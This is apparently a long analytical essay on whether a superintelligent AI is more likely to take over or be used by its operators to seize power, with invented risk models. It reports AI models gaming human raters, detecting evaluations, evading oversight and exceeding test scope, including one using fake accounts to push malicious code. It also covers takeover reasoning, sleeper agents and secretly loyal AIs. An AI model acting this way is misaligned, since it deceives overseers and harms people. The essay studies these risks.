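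Thorstad also points out that exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in chess ratings, weather prediction and other tasks. Ord replies to this kind of argument that chess ratings are logarithmic, so the same progress looks exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Neither scale shows whether an AI could overpower a government, the ability that matters for both failures. If everyone else is far enough behind, a takeover might also be possible without the machine Thorstad has in mind, which is orders of magnitude more intelligent than an average person.

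### The evidence in late 2026

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Some parts of the research were becoming automated, but humans remained involved.

The following month, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The term here means AI helping scientists design, train and debug its successors. AI agents already control some of the computing power used to develop the next Gemini models, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026).

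Both accounts could be true. If new ideas are getting harder to find, AI might be doing a lot of useful work that only keeps progress on its old trend. The situation may also have changed between the report and the interview. The October finding is better evidence about acceleration, because AI can be a "major factor" in progress without making it faster than before.

Neither account describes a hard takeoff already under way. This is only weak evidence against a future one, because bottlenecks could hide most of the speed-up until people are hardly needed.

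### Speed and obedience

A faster takeoff lowers *a*, the chance that the first superintelligent AI obeys its operators, mainly because safety tests go out of date sooner. Suppose a thorough set of tests takes six months. If AI doubles in efficiency every three months, by the end the newest system is four times as efficient as the one tested. If it doubles every two weeks, the newest system is about 8,000 times as efficient. Developers who wait for the results may lose their lead.

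Ord expects self-improvement to speed up AI's capabilities more than it speeds up safety research, deliberation inside companies and society's ability to respond. Larger jumps between releases would also stop people from learning from the damage that moderately powerful AIs do. And when AI builds its successors, a single misaligned system could deliberately corrupt all of them. This is a more practical concern now that AI agents manage computing power at Google.

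AI can do safety research too. If a thousand AI researchers can do six months of testing in a week, the developers may lose little by moving fast. This would help, but the developers would need to trust the AI that ran the tests, which could itself be misaligned. Checking its conclusions takes human time, unless they leave the checking to AI as well.

### Speed and power

The same speed makes a lead more valuable. Suppose one developer is three months ahead of its nearest rival. If AI doubles in efficiency once a year, the leader's AI is about 19% more efficient than the rival's. If it doubles every two weeks, the leader's is about ninety times as efficient. Efficiency isn't the same as military or political power, but a 19% advantage is unlikely to be enough to defeat a government, while a ninetyfold advantage might be.

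Davidson and colleagues expect an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, which would be the fastest kind, to concentrate power the most. Whoever had the most chips and the best algorithms at the start would control it. That could be a single company, whose leaders might use AI to stage a coup. If progress also needed better chips, firms and governments in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would have some influence over it, so more people could refuse to cooperate.

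Governments would have trouble reacting to a hard takeoff in time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) imagines the technological and political changes of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. The Manhattan Project would begin in October 1926, and the first atomic bomb would fall on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours. For decision-makers, this would be like living through the real century awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. MacAskill and Moorhouse think advanced AI is likely to produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade, and a hard takeoff could be faster still. They also mention that the US Food and Drug Administration must announce its advisory committee meetings at least 15 days ahead. If AI doubled every two weeks, it would double once before such a meeting could begin.

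A lead gives only limited power. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligent AI. They also report the view that espionage would make any advantage short-lived. The espionage argument is weaker in a hard takeoff, because a stolen model would be far behind by the time the thief had it running.

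A large lead doesn't necessarily put the operators in charge in any ordinary sense. They too would, in effect, be awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Even if the AI were perfectly obedient, they would mostly approve plans they had no time to check, and their control would consist of the AI still caring what they wanted. That might be enough to make someone a dictator, but the dictator would understand very little of how the regime worked.

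### Which danger grows more

A large lead and slow governments help a disobedient AI as well as a human usurper. Speed therefore tends to raise both *s*, the chance that a disobedient AI takes over, and *g*, the chance that operators seize power with an obedient one. Each is the chance of an attempt multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. The numbers below are again invented. Attempts by either the AI or the operators succeed half the time in the slow takeoff and always succeed in the fast ones. A disobedient AI makes an attempt 80% of the time in every row. Operators with an obedient AI do so 10% of the time, except in the third row, where it is 30%.

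| | *a* | *s* | *g* | Misaligned takeover | Malicious control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow takeoff | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.045 |
| Fast, operators no more tempted | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Fast, operators three times as tempted | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Fast, alignment usually fails | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.02 |

On these assumptions, a faster takeoff always makes misaligned takeover more likely, because disobedience becomes more common and more likely to succeed. Malicious control becomes more likely only if *g* rises by a larger factor than *a* falls, as it does in the two middle rows. In the bottom row, malicious control is less likely than in the slow takeoff, because there is rarely an obedient AI to misuse. That row is close to the world Alexander expected.

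Which danger grows more depends on how speed affects the AI and its operators. If speed multiplies the chance of success by the same factor for both, the larger lead doesn't change the ratio between the two dangers, and the fall in obedience makes misaligned takeover relatively more likely. Malicious control becomes relatively more likely only if speed makes operators more willing to seize power, or helps them succeed more than it helps a disobedient AI, and this increase outweighs the fall in the odds of obedience. Between the first and third rows, those odds fall from 9:1 to 4:1, a factor of 2.25, but operators become three times as willing to seize power, so malicious control becomes relatively more likely.

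A faster takeoff could make people more or less willing to seize power. An operator who fears that a rival is a few weeks behind may feel forced to act before the lead disappears, while one surprised by the takeoff might have no plan for seizing anything. A human usurper starts with advantages such as legal authority and access to the computers, whereas a disobedient AI must first get past its own operators. A hard takeoff gives those operators less time to catch it, so speed may help the AI more. There is no special reason to think that speed greatly increases people's willingness to seize power, so a faster takeoff probably makes misaligned AI takeover a larger share of the total danger.

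### A slow takeoff with several AIs

If takeoff takes years, several developers and governments may have AIs of similar strength, as OpenAI's founders hoped, so nobody would get a decisive advantage straight away. Developers would also see more failures in weak systems and could fix them, but this would help with strong systems only if they fail in similar ways. Any one attempt to take control, whether by a misaligned AI or a malicious human, would therefore be less likely to succeed. But there may be more attempts because more people would have capable AI, and some of them could do mass harm without taking control.

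A slower takeoff also gives people who want power more time to gain it. Over five years, a head of state could gradually replace disloyal officials with AI, or an ambitious executive could make a government dependent on the company, and neither would need a sudden lead. If a slow takeoff helps mainly because developers make AI more obedient, the risks from misaligned AI and human misuse both shrink, but human misuse becomes a larger share of the remaining risk.

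In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find plausible, AI progress begins at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and becomes extremely fast only after AI and robots have automated the whole chip industry. Power would be spread most widely in this scenario, because the feedback loop would depend on mines, power stations and factories in many countries. They suggest that authoritarian countries might have an edge over democracies in expanding industry that quickly, so some of the comparably capable AIs could belong to rulers who already face few checks. In another of their scenarios, software rapidly improves about a thousandfold and then stalls. The leader would have a large advantage and a strong reason to use it before its rivals caught up, as it would know they were going to.

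## How likely is it that the first superintelligent AI obeys its makers?

A slower takeoff gives developers more time to make an AI obedient, but the extra time helps only if they have methods that work. Training adjusts billions of numbers in a modern AI until its behavior scores well. Developers don't write its goals in code, so they have to infer them, mostly from how it behaves.

### What training rewards

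Developers can't reward an AI for wanting the right things, so they reward something they can measure, such as high ratings from human judges. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) mentions an AI that people tried to train this way to grasp an object. It learned instead to move its hand so that it only appeared to the judges to be grasping the object. Ratings are a good guide to what people want only when the judges understand what the AI is doing, and much of a superintelligent AI's work would be beyond their understanding.

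Goal misgeneralization could happen even with a perfect scoring rule. Suppose developers train an AI to find the exit of a maze, and a green arrow marks the exit in every training maze. An AI that wants to reach exits and one that wants to reach green arrows will get identical scores until someone moves the arrow away from the exit. Carlsmith thinks the unintended goal may often be easier to learn, because it is simpler or gives quicker feedback. In a simulation by Ackley and Littman, trees hid creatures from predators, and the creatures evolved such a strong attraction to trees that the older ones starved rather than leave them.

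An AI with an unrelated long-term goal could also score well. If it understands that behaving well in training leads to deployment and then influence, it has a reason to behave well whatever its goal is. Carlsmith allows that AIs that care about the task for its own sake might score best instead, but scores alone don't distinguish the two kinds of AI.

A superintelligent AI would understand its instructions, and it would probably know what its operators want better than they do. But it might not care, just as a con artist can know exactly what a victim wants without caring whether the victim gets it.

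Alexander warned that good behavior in a weak AI may not last as the AI becomes stronger. Hadshar describes a 2022 experiment in which AIs trained on a flawed reward strayed further from the intended goal the more capable they were, sometimes very suddenly. Strength also changes an AI's incentives. A weak AI with unintended goals does best by cooperating, because people would catch and correct it if it didn't. Carlsmith thinks it might keep cooperating long after deployment, until seizing power was worth the risk.

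### Power as a means to other goals

Not every AI with an unintended goal seeks power over people. Carlsmith imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid and, during certain storms, sends electricity only to town A, although its designers wanted it to supply town B as well. This could do a lot of harm, but the AI isn't trying to gain power over anyone.

Carlsmith's version of the *instrumental convergence* hypothesis holds that an AI that makes plans, understands how it could gain power and pursues unintended goals will by default also seek power in ways its designers didn't intend. This is because almost any goal is easier to achieve for an AI that stays switched on, keeps its goals unchanged, gets smarter, and acquires technology and resources.

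OpenAI saw a rudimentary version of this when it trained two teams of AIs to play hide and seek in a simulated room. Nobody rewarded the AIs for controlling the blocks and ramps, but the hiders learned to lock them in place so that the seekers couldn't use them. This is fairly weak evidence about superintelligent AI, because the room contained little else to control and nobody was trying to train the AIs not to take control of things.

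A common objection is that most people are intelligent and make plans without wanting to rule anyone. Carlsmith replies that people's restraint depends partly on their circumstances. Few people try to found a billion-dollar company, because it takes enormous effort and the odds are poor, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar check. For an AI that came out of a hard takeoff with a decisive advantage, taking power would be more like picking up the check than founding the company.

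An AI might also have something like people's moral scruples. The AI running the grid could be safe if it never considered plans that involve seizing power. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher whose comments Carlsmith cites, compares this to murder, which most people rarely even consider. Carlsmith answers that murder would seldom help most people get what they want. If seizing power would help an AI get what it wants, the AI has to overlook a good plan every time, though it knows enough to find it. Carlsmith calls training an AI to do this "a delicate dance", but he doesn't rule it out.

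### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith turned the argument into six premises about what would happen by 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability in 2021 |
|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands how power works | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
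| 3. It is much harder to build such AI so that it won't seek power in unintended ways than to build AI that will, but still looks attractive to deploy | 40% |
| 4. Some deployed AI does seek power in unintended ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% |
| 6. The loss of power is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces how good humanity's future can be | 95% |

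Multiplying the probabilities of Carlsmith's premises gives about 5%. He called the estimate unstable, and his low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Both figures predate ChatGPT, so they are now more useful for showing where people disagree than as forecasts.

Only premises 3 to 5 matter for comparing the two failures, because the comparison already assumes that someone builds superintelligent AI, and premise 6 is about how bad the outcome would be. Multiplying the probabilities of premises 3 to 5 gives 40% × 65% × 40%, or about 10%.

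A hard takeoff would probably make that figure higher. Carlsmith doubted premise 4 mainly because he expected smaller accidents to serve as warnings, and he thought society was more likely to recover from large ones if the takeoff was slow. If premises 4 and 5 each rose to 90%, the product would be about 32%, which corresponds to roughly *a* = 0.6 and *s* = 0.81 in the formula. Malicious control would then be the more likely failure only if operators with an obedient AI seized power more than 54% of the time.

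Premise 3 compares how hard two kinds of AI are to build, so it translates only roughly into the chance that the first superintelligent AI disobeys. That chance also depends on how careful the developer is, because a careful one might manage the harder task and a careless one could fail even if obedience were fairly easy to achieve.

### Is extreme power worth the trouble?

The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin accepts that power is useful but doubts that an AI would want extreme amounts of it. As Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung summarize his argument, whether an action promotes a goal depends on the alternatives. An AI would therefore have reason to disempower humanity only if that served its goal better than acquiring a moderate amount of power or using a method specialized for that goal. Taking over the world has drawbacks and risks, and for many goals the extra power may add very little.

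Two invented examples show when this objection works. Suppose an AI wants to cure one disease. It has a 95% chance of succeeding by ordinary means and a 99% chance if it first takes over the world, but people will shut it down if it tries to take over and fails. The attempt makes sense only if its chance of working is above 0.95 / 0.99, or about 96%. Now suppose the AI wants to perform as many calculations as possible, and could perform a thousand times as many if it ruled the world. If it cares only about the expected number of calculations, the attempt makes sense even if its chance of working is just above 0.1%.

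Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a sufficiently superior AI would find a takeover easy, so it would give up little by attempting one. They add that developers have strong incentives to build AI with open-ended goals, which more resources would always help to advance. Even if there were a better way to achieve those goals than seeking power, an AI that can do many things at once could do both, just as people who know that water matters most for staying alive still look after their health in other ways.

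Sharadin's objection is a good reason to doubt that an AI slightly ahead of its rivals would attempt a takeover. It is less reassuring about a hard takeoff, which could raise the chance of a successful takeover above 96% even for the AI with the modest goal. But that AI would still gain only four percentage points, so a fairly mild dislike of harming people could stop it. Stopping an AI with an open-ended goal would take a much stronger dislike.

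### Habits instead of goals

Another objection builds on the earlier point that a trained AI may have competing habits and no overall goal. In one common kind of training, the system learns which actions have led to reward in which situations, but doesn't necessarily learn to want the reward. It might then act like a driver who brakes at a red light without thinking about accidents.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect very capable AI to plan anyway, because this kind of training doesn't prevent the network from making plans internally. They add that habits could be dangerous even without planning. Training strengthens whatever habits lead to success, and gaining resources or influence helps with many tasks.

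A superintelligent AI is by definition good at strategy, so it could plan well, but it might want nothing beyond the task it was given. A good engineer can spend years planning bridges without wanting the world to contain as many bridges as possible. Carlsmith thinks short-term goals would help, because an AI that cares only about the next hour has little reason to start a long conspiracy. But he expects people to want AI that can run factories, companies and scientific experiments over long periods, and training on long tasks seems likely to produce longer-term goals. In a hard takeoff driven by software, the AI's main job would be a long research program.

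Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung would still be worried even if both objections succeeded. They imagine hearing that superintelligent aliens are on their way to Earth, and that we can't predict what the aliens want. The situation would be dangerous enough to worry about even if every argument that the aliens are hostile were flawed. The comparison is fair to the extent that developers don't know what their AI wants. But nobody on Earth trained the aliens, and the case for optimism starts from the fact that developers do train their AI.

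### Why it might obey

Unlike evolution, AI developers are trying to produce something that won't seize power, and they can penalize every attempt they see. Carlsmith gives this a lot of weight, and it is one reason he thought premise 3 was more likely false than true. He found it plausible that heavy penalties for any power-seeking that developers can observe would remove much of the problem. But developers can only penalize what they observe, so the same penalties also reward an AI for not being caught.

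Developers can watch an AI far more closely than parents can watch a child. They can record everything it writes, put identical copies through thousands of situations, search for the situations in which it behaves worst, and go back to an earlier version if they don't like the result. They can also examine its neural network. Parents get one attempt and can't see into the child's head, yet most children don't grow up to be criminals. But a child starts with a brain much like its parents' brains, and an AI doesn't.

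An AI that learns to predict human writing has to learn concepts such as promises, harm and permission. If these are natural ways to divide up the human world, any capable learner may end up with similar concepts. The problem with the maze was that "find the green arrow" is simpler than "find the exit". But for an AI that already has a good concept of what its operators want, "do what they want" might be the simplest goal that fits its training.

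The goal "do what raters would rate highly" is about as simple as obedience, and it fits the ratings better because it also covers the cases where the AI fooled the raters. The argument from natural concepts gives reason to think that bizarre goals, such as an obsession with trees, are less likely, but it gives less reason to expect an obedient AI rather than one that only wants approval.

Bales suggests in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that imperfect control might still be enough to give an AI a minimal respect for humans. Or training might teach it firm rules against certain means, including those that hurt people, whatever its goals are. Bales doesn't defend these possibilities in detail, but he guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably, partly because he expects people to act to reduce the risk. A hard takeoff weakens that reason.

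### How models behaved in 2025 and 2026

By late 2026, AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which they couldn't do if they regularly ignored what people wanted. Most of this work is routine, and an AI has little to gain by disobeying. Tests of hacking ability are more revealing, because developers remove the safeguards that would normally stop the model from hacking and ask it to break into something.

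Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during such tests. The evaluators had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but had connected it to the internet by mistake. If Claude believed them, its error was more like Christiano's assistant buying the wrong fruit than like a rebellion. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. That is reassuring about this kind of incident, but the search began by looking for signs of internet access, so it can't measure how often models disregard their instructions in other ways. An earlier, smaller search had also missed one of the four cases.

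Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute gave a worse result. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, this time with internet access deliberately left on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model acted outside the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

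The rate of 9 in 43 comes from an unusual kind of test and is little evidence about ordinary use. The incident also doesn't show that the model was seeking power for itself. If it was trying to get the data, it was pursuing its assigned task by means nobody had approved. But according to the argument from instrumental goals, this is how trouble would begin, with an AI that treats influence over people as a useful step towards something else.

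Newer models behaved better in these tests. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models detecting that they were being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a safety document published with the model in November 2026, reports more signs that the model detected when it was being evaluated. Developers have also found that some advanced models can evade parts of their oversight.

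Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that its models were very unlikely to be severely misaligned throughout their behavior without anyone noticing. Anthropic still raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", as the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out. Anthropic also acknowledged that models might recognize when they were being tested more often than it believed, and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

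METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because the safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but METR says none of its conclusions were changed.

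An AI too weak to take over is safe whether or not it is obedient. Limited capability therefore makes *s*, the chance that a disobedient AI takes over, very low for current models, but it is no evidence that *a* is high. This protection would also disappear in a hard takeoff. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had already given limited capability as one reason for agreeing that two earlier Claude models posed little risk. By November 2026 that reason looked less secure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged the risk of catastrophe low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

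Some people inside the companies are more worried. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios article citing more than two dozen unnamed sources, Mills (2026) reported that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. The sources said these models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI told Axios it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

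These employees know about models that outsiders can't test, so their views deserve some weight, though people who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues. A model may be "unsafe to release" because it ignores its developers, or because it would obey customers who want to break into computers. The reports of failed containment suggest the first problem, but without details of the tests it is hard to tell how serious the failures were.

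### From current models to a superintelligent one

Current models are evidence against the view that the first superintelligent AI will almost certainly obey nobody. When Alexander wrote in 2015, no AI could follow an open-ended instruction in plain English, and it was reasonable to wonder whether anyone could build one that understood what people meant. That has turned out to be much easier than many people feared. It is harder to test whether an AI would still do what people meant when it had a real opportunity to do something else.

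Suppose developers think a new AI is equally likely to be obedient or to have hidden goals, and that an obedient AI has a 99% chance of passing their safety tests. If an AI with hidden goals can't recognize the tests and passes only 20% of the time, a pass raises the chance of obedience from 50% to 83%. If it recognizes most of the tests and passes 90% of the time, a pass raises the chance only to 52%. So even a long record of good behavior may be weak evidence of obedience if the AI can tell when it is being watched. Bad behavior is more informative, since a fully obedient AI would have no reason for it and an AI with hidden goals would try to avoid it.

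Developers also can't safely test how the AI would behave if it really could overpower everyone. They can simulate that situation, but a superintelligent AI might recognize the simulation. If they give it the real opportunity, a failure could be permanent.

Developers might avoid such a large leap by moving in smaller steps, using each generation of AI to help train and check the next. Evidence about current models would then apply directly to the next generation, but only indirectly to the tenth. If each of ten steps has an independent 95% chance of preserving obedience, the chance that all ten do is about 60%. It rises to about 90% if each step has a 99% chance. With the earlier illustrative values of *s* = 0.8 and *g* = 0.1, malicious control became the more likely failure when *a* was above 0.89, which would require nearly 99% at every step. The steps may not be independent, and an obedient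 generation could repair flaws it inherited. But METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods suggest that developers can't yet establish a chance close to 99% even for the models they already have.

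## If the AI obeys, how likely is it that someone uses it to seize power?

If the first superintelligent AI does what its operators want, the chance that someone uses it to seize power (*g* in the formula) depends on who can give it orders, whether any of those people would try, and whether they would succeed. History gives only indirect evidence, because every past usurper needed human helpers.

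### Who could give the orders

Ordinary users are in the worst position to seize power. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar note that companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. They expect companies to hold back the most dangerous abilities, such as weapons design, for much longer. In a takeoff that lasted weeks, customers would still have a model from before it started. They might do a lot of harm with it, but they would have little chance of overpowering the company with the newer one.

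Someone who steals the model's weights gets an AI as good as the developer's was on the day of the theft, but running it takes chips. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think a leading company could probably run millions or even billions of copies of an AI as efficient as the human brain by 2030. A criminal gang with some rented servers could run very few. A foreign government with its own data centers would be a more serious threat, although it would have to steal the model early, before the developer's AI had improved far beyond it.

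The developer's own staff are better placed than any outsider to seize power with an obedient AI. Some have access to "helpful-only" models, which lack most of the safeguards that make public models refuse harmful requests, and engineers often retrain models as part of their work. Fewer staff will probably have such access in future, because companies have good reasons to restrict it as models become more dangerous, and most human researchers won't need it once AI does the research. But the head of the company could demand unmonitored use of the best model, arguing that monitoring wastes time or creates legal risk, and employees would find it hard to refuse.

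A head of state has an army, a police force and legal authority over the company. These powers may not help much in the first weeks of a hard takeoff, because the head of state would first have to find out what the company had built. An official running a government AI project would have both state authority and daily access to the AI. But unless a government had already taken over the project, the head of the company that built the AI would be best able to command it at the start. A government's chances improve over time, since it can send police to the company's offices and data centers.

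The risk also depends on whether people hold this position separately or jointly. Suppose that anyone who commands the AI alone has a 5% chance of trying to seize power and an 80% chance of succeeding if they try. With one such person, *g* is 4%. If five people each command their own copies, the chance that at least one tries rises to about 23%, but the other four can use their copies to resist. If the AI accepts major orders only when all five agree, an ambitious person has to persuade the rest. Joint approval could lower *g* a lot, although five executives who owe their jobs to the same boss may not be much safer than the boss alone.

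### Doing without human helpers

Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going. Any of them can refuse, and their refusal can alert everyone else. In October 1973, President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy both refused and left office. The next official in line carried out the order, but the public outcry soon forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor. Obedient AIs in those jobs would have dismissed the prosecutor without resigning in protest.

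A plot is more likely to stay secret if it needs fewer people. If it needs fifty and each has a 5% chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is about 8%, compared with about 86% if it needs three. Real conspirators choose people they trust, so a large plot would probably do better than 8%, but a plot with only AI helpers has no human accomplices who could expose it.

Some coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, according to *AI-enabled coups*, because the plotters kept other forces from intervening. In a mature democracy, soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too, so anyone who joined a plot would expect to lose. Robots that simply obeyed orders would not need convincing that the coup would succeed.

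AI would also make the new ruler more secure after taking power. Strikes and civil disobedience would have little effect if AI could do the strikers' jobs. Past dictators had to keep their generals and police chiefs reasonably happy, but a ruler with enough loyal AIs could replace them too.

### Three ways to get obedient helpers

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three developments that would make a coup easier. One is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to an institution's leader. They don't expect this by default, because there would be pressure to build AIs that follow the law. But even leaders who don't plan to seize power have reasons to want obedient AIs, and it is hard to specify in advance when a military AI should refuse an order. In one of their scenarios, an army facing a rival power rushes to deploy robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state. The training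 doesn't make clear which comes first when the two conflict, so the robots sometimes follow illegal orders. They could carry out a coup even if nobody was planning one when the army bought them.

Another is a *secret loyalty*, a hidden disposition, deliberately put into an AI, to serve one person or group. The AI would appear to follow the law until that person or group needed its help. A whole AI workforce could come from a few compromised models, which could also pass the loyalty on to the models they help to build. Researchers have already made "sleeper agents", AIs that hide their true goals until they can act on them. A secret loyalty could be very hard to detect for a government or auditor whose own AI was much weaker than the developer's.

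The third is exclusive access to AI that is superhuman at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. If many people had such an AI, they could keep each other in check. But by April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever topped the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test for AI, and a hard takeoff would widen the gaps between companies. Davidson estimated a 40% chance that software improvements alone would produce three years' worth of progress in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. In that case, a company four months ahead would have about the same lead over its rivals as ChatGPT had over GPT-2, which OpenAI released about three years earlier.

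Exclusive access to the AI is probably the greatest danger in the first weeks of a hard takeoff. AIs that are openly or secretly loyal to a usurper are most useful when armies and governments already rely on AI, and a few weeks into a takeoff most soldiers and officials would still be human. But someone could make an AI secretly loyal during the takeoff and benefit years later, after governments had adopted it or its successors.

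Even a superintelligent AI might need time to turn its advantage into power over a country. Weapons have to be manufactured, and a usurper can't hack an army's robots until the army has some. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, says an AI with a very large advantage might overpower a country through strategy and persuasion, or by quickly building a secret military force, but calls this route "even more sci-fi" than a coup with military robots. If that route doesn't work, the usurper has to wait for institutions to adopt AI, which gives other people more time to respond.

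### What coups suggest about motive

More than 200 coups succeeded around the world between 1950 and 2010, according to *AI-enabled coups*. The world had about 150 countries on average over that period, so this is roughly one coup per country every 45 years. But 80,000 Hours notes that mature democracies almost never have coups, and that democracies rarely slide all the way into dictatorship.

Rich democracies probably have so few coups mainly because an ambitious general can't find enough people to go along, rather than because nobody there wants to rule. Their historical coup rate is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if AI replaced those people. The higher rate elsewhere is a poor guide too, since it comes largely from soldiers and politicians in unstable states, who may be very different from the head of a software company.

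### Malevolent leaders

Some people want power badly and care little about whom they hurt. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) defines malevolence using four traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad: Machiavellianism (manipulating people for one's own ends), narcissism, psychopathy (which includes callousness and a lack of guilt) and sadism. Althaus and Baumann argue that Hitler, Mao, Stalin and many other dictators clearly had some of these traits to a high degree. They suggest that people with such traits may be overrepresented among business, military and political leaders, because they tend to be obsessed with gaining power and may be better at getting it.

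Althaus and Baumann acknowledge weaknesses in this evidence. Historians may look harder for cruelty in leaders who did great harm and overlook it in those who did good. Political instability and extreme ideologies also help explain atrocities, and they favor ruthless people over those reluctant to murder or betray anyone. Some leaders who rose in autocratic systems, such as Mikhail Gorbachev, governed far less brutally than Stalin did.

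*What is malevolence?*, a later review of the research, cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier studies) of 11,497 adults in Western countries. The meta-analysis put the rate of psychopathy at about 4.5%, and at 12.9% in samples from certain professional groups, including managers and executives. The rate depends heavily on the test. A standard clinical checklist gives only 1.2% for adults in general, but critics say it puts too much weight on criminal behavior, which would miss people clever enough to avoid conviction. Questionnaires are also unreliable, because people with psychopathic traits have good reason to lie on them.

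Studies of leadership itself are more reassuring. Researchers at Iowa State and the University of Alabama combined 92 studies and found that people with psychopathic tendencies were somewhat more likely to become leaders, but the link was weak, and they found no evidence that psychopaths fill executive suites (Iowa State University, 2018). Writing for SPSP, they added that organizations fail to screen out men with these tendencies when choosing leaders. Another meta-analysis, *Narcissism and Leadership*, found that narcissists were more likely to become leaders but no more effective once they did. Extraversion explained their advantage, so organizations may be selecting some narcissists because they are outgoing.

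If the survey figures applied to the heads of AI companies, the head of the first company to build a hard-takeoff AI would have between a one in twenty and a one in eight chance of being psychopathic. This isn't an estimate of *g*, because most people with psychopathic traits never attempt anything like a coup, and the impulsiveness that often comes with psychopathy makes it harder to carry out a long plan. Althaus and Baumann also expect malevolent people to take more risks with AI and ignore more warning signs, which should make them somewhat less common among people whose AI obeys.

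Colleagues can't easily tell who is dangerous. Althaus and Baumann recall that Winston Churchill thought Neville Chamberlain had been wrong to trust Hitler, but didn't think he was making the same mistake with Stalin. A leader's sincere ideals aren't much protection either. *What is malevolence?* points out that Stalin repeatedly risked death and imprisonment for communism, and that a narcissist may honestly believe that nobody else can save the world. That belief would be especially dangerous in someone about to control a superintelligent AI, because it would be partly true that the future depended on them.

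### Opportunity and fear

People without these traits might also seize power if they had an easy way to do it. Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk about this worry in 2017. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think many potential usurpers are opportunists, who would act only if they happened to have the means. Their character before a takeoff is therefore a poor guide to what they would do during one.

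Fear of what others will do is another possible motive. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a scenario published in October 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, follows the CEO of a fictional company called OpenBrain. The CEO wants the best possible future for humanity but also likes being in control, and fears that a panicking government will nationalize the company, regulate it out of existence or misuse its AI. Making the AI secretly loyal to the CEO seems to solve all of these problems, and the CEO puts off deciding whether to use that loyalty. In a similar scenario in *AI-enabled coups*, the head of a government AI project fears that Pentagon officials will turn the technology into a weapon, so he has future systems built to be secretly loyal to him.

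These stories are fictional, but their reasoning is fairly ordinary and could persuade even someone who would prefer to share power. For example, a leader might value shared power at 10, their own rule at 6 and a rival's rule at 0. If seizing power is certain to work, it is worth 6. Holding back is worth 10 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that the rival will seize power instead. The leader does better by seizing power once *p* is above 40%.

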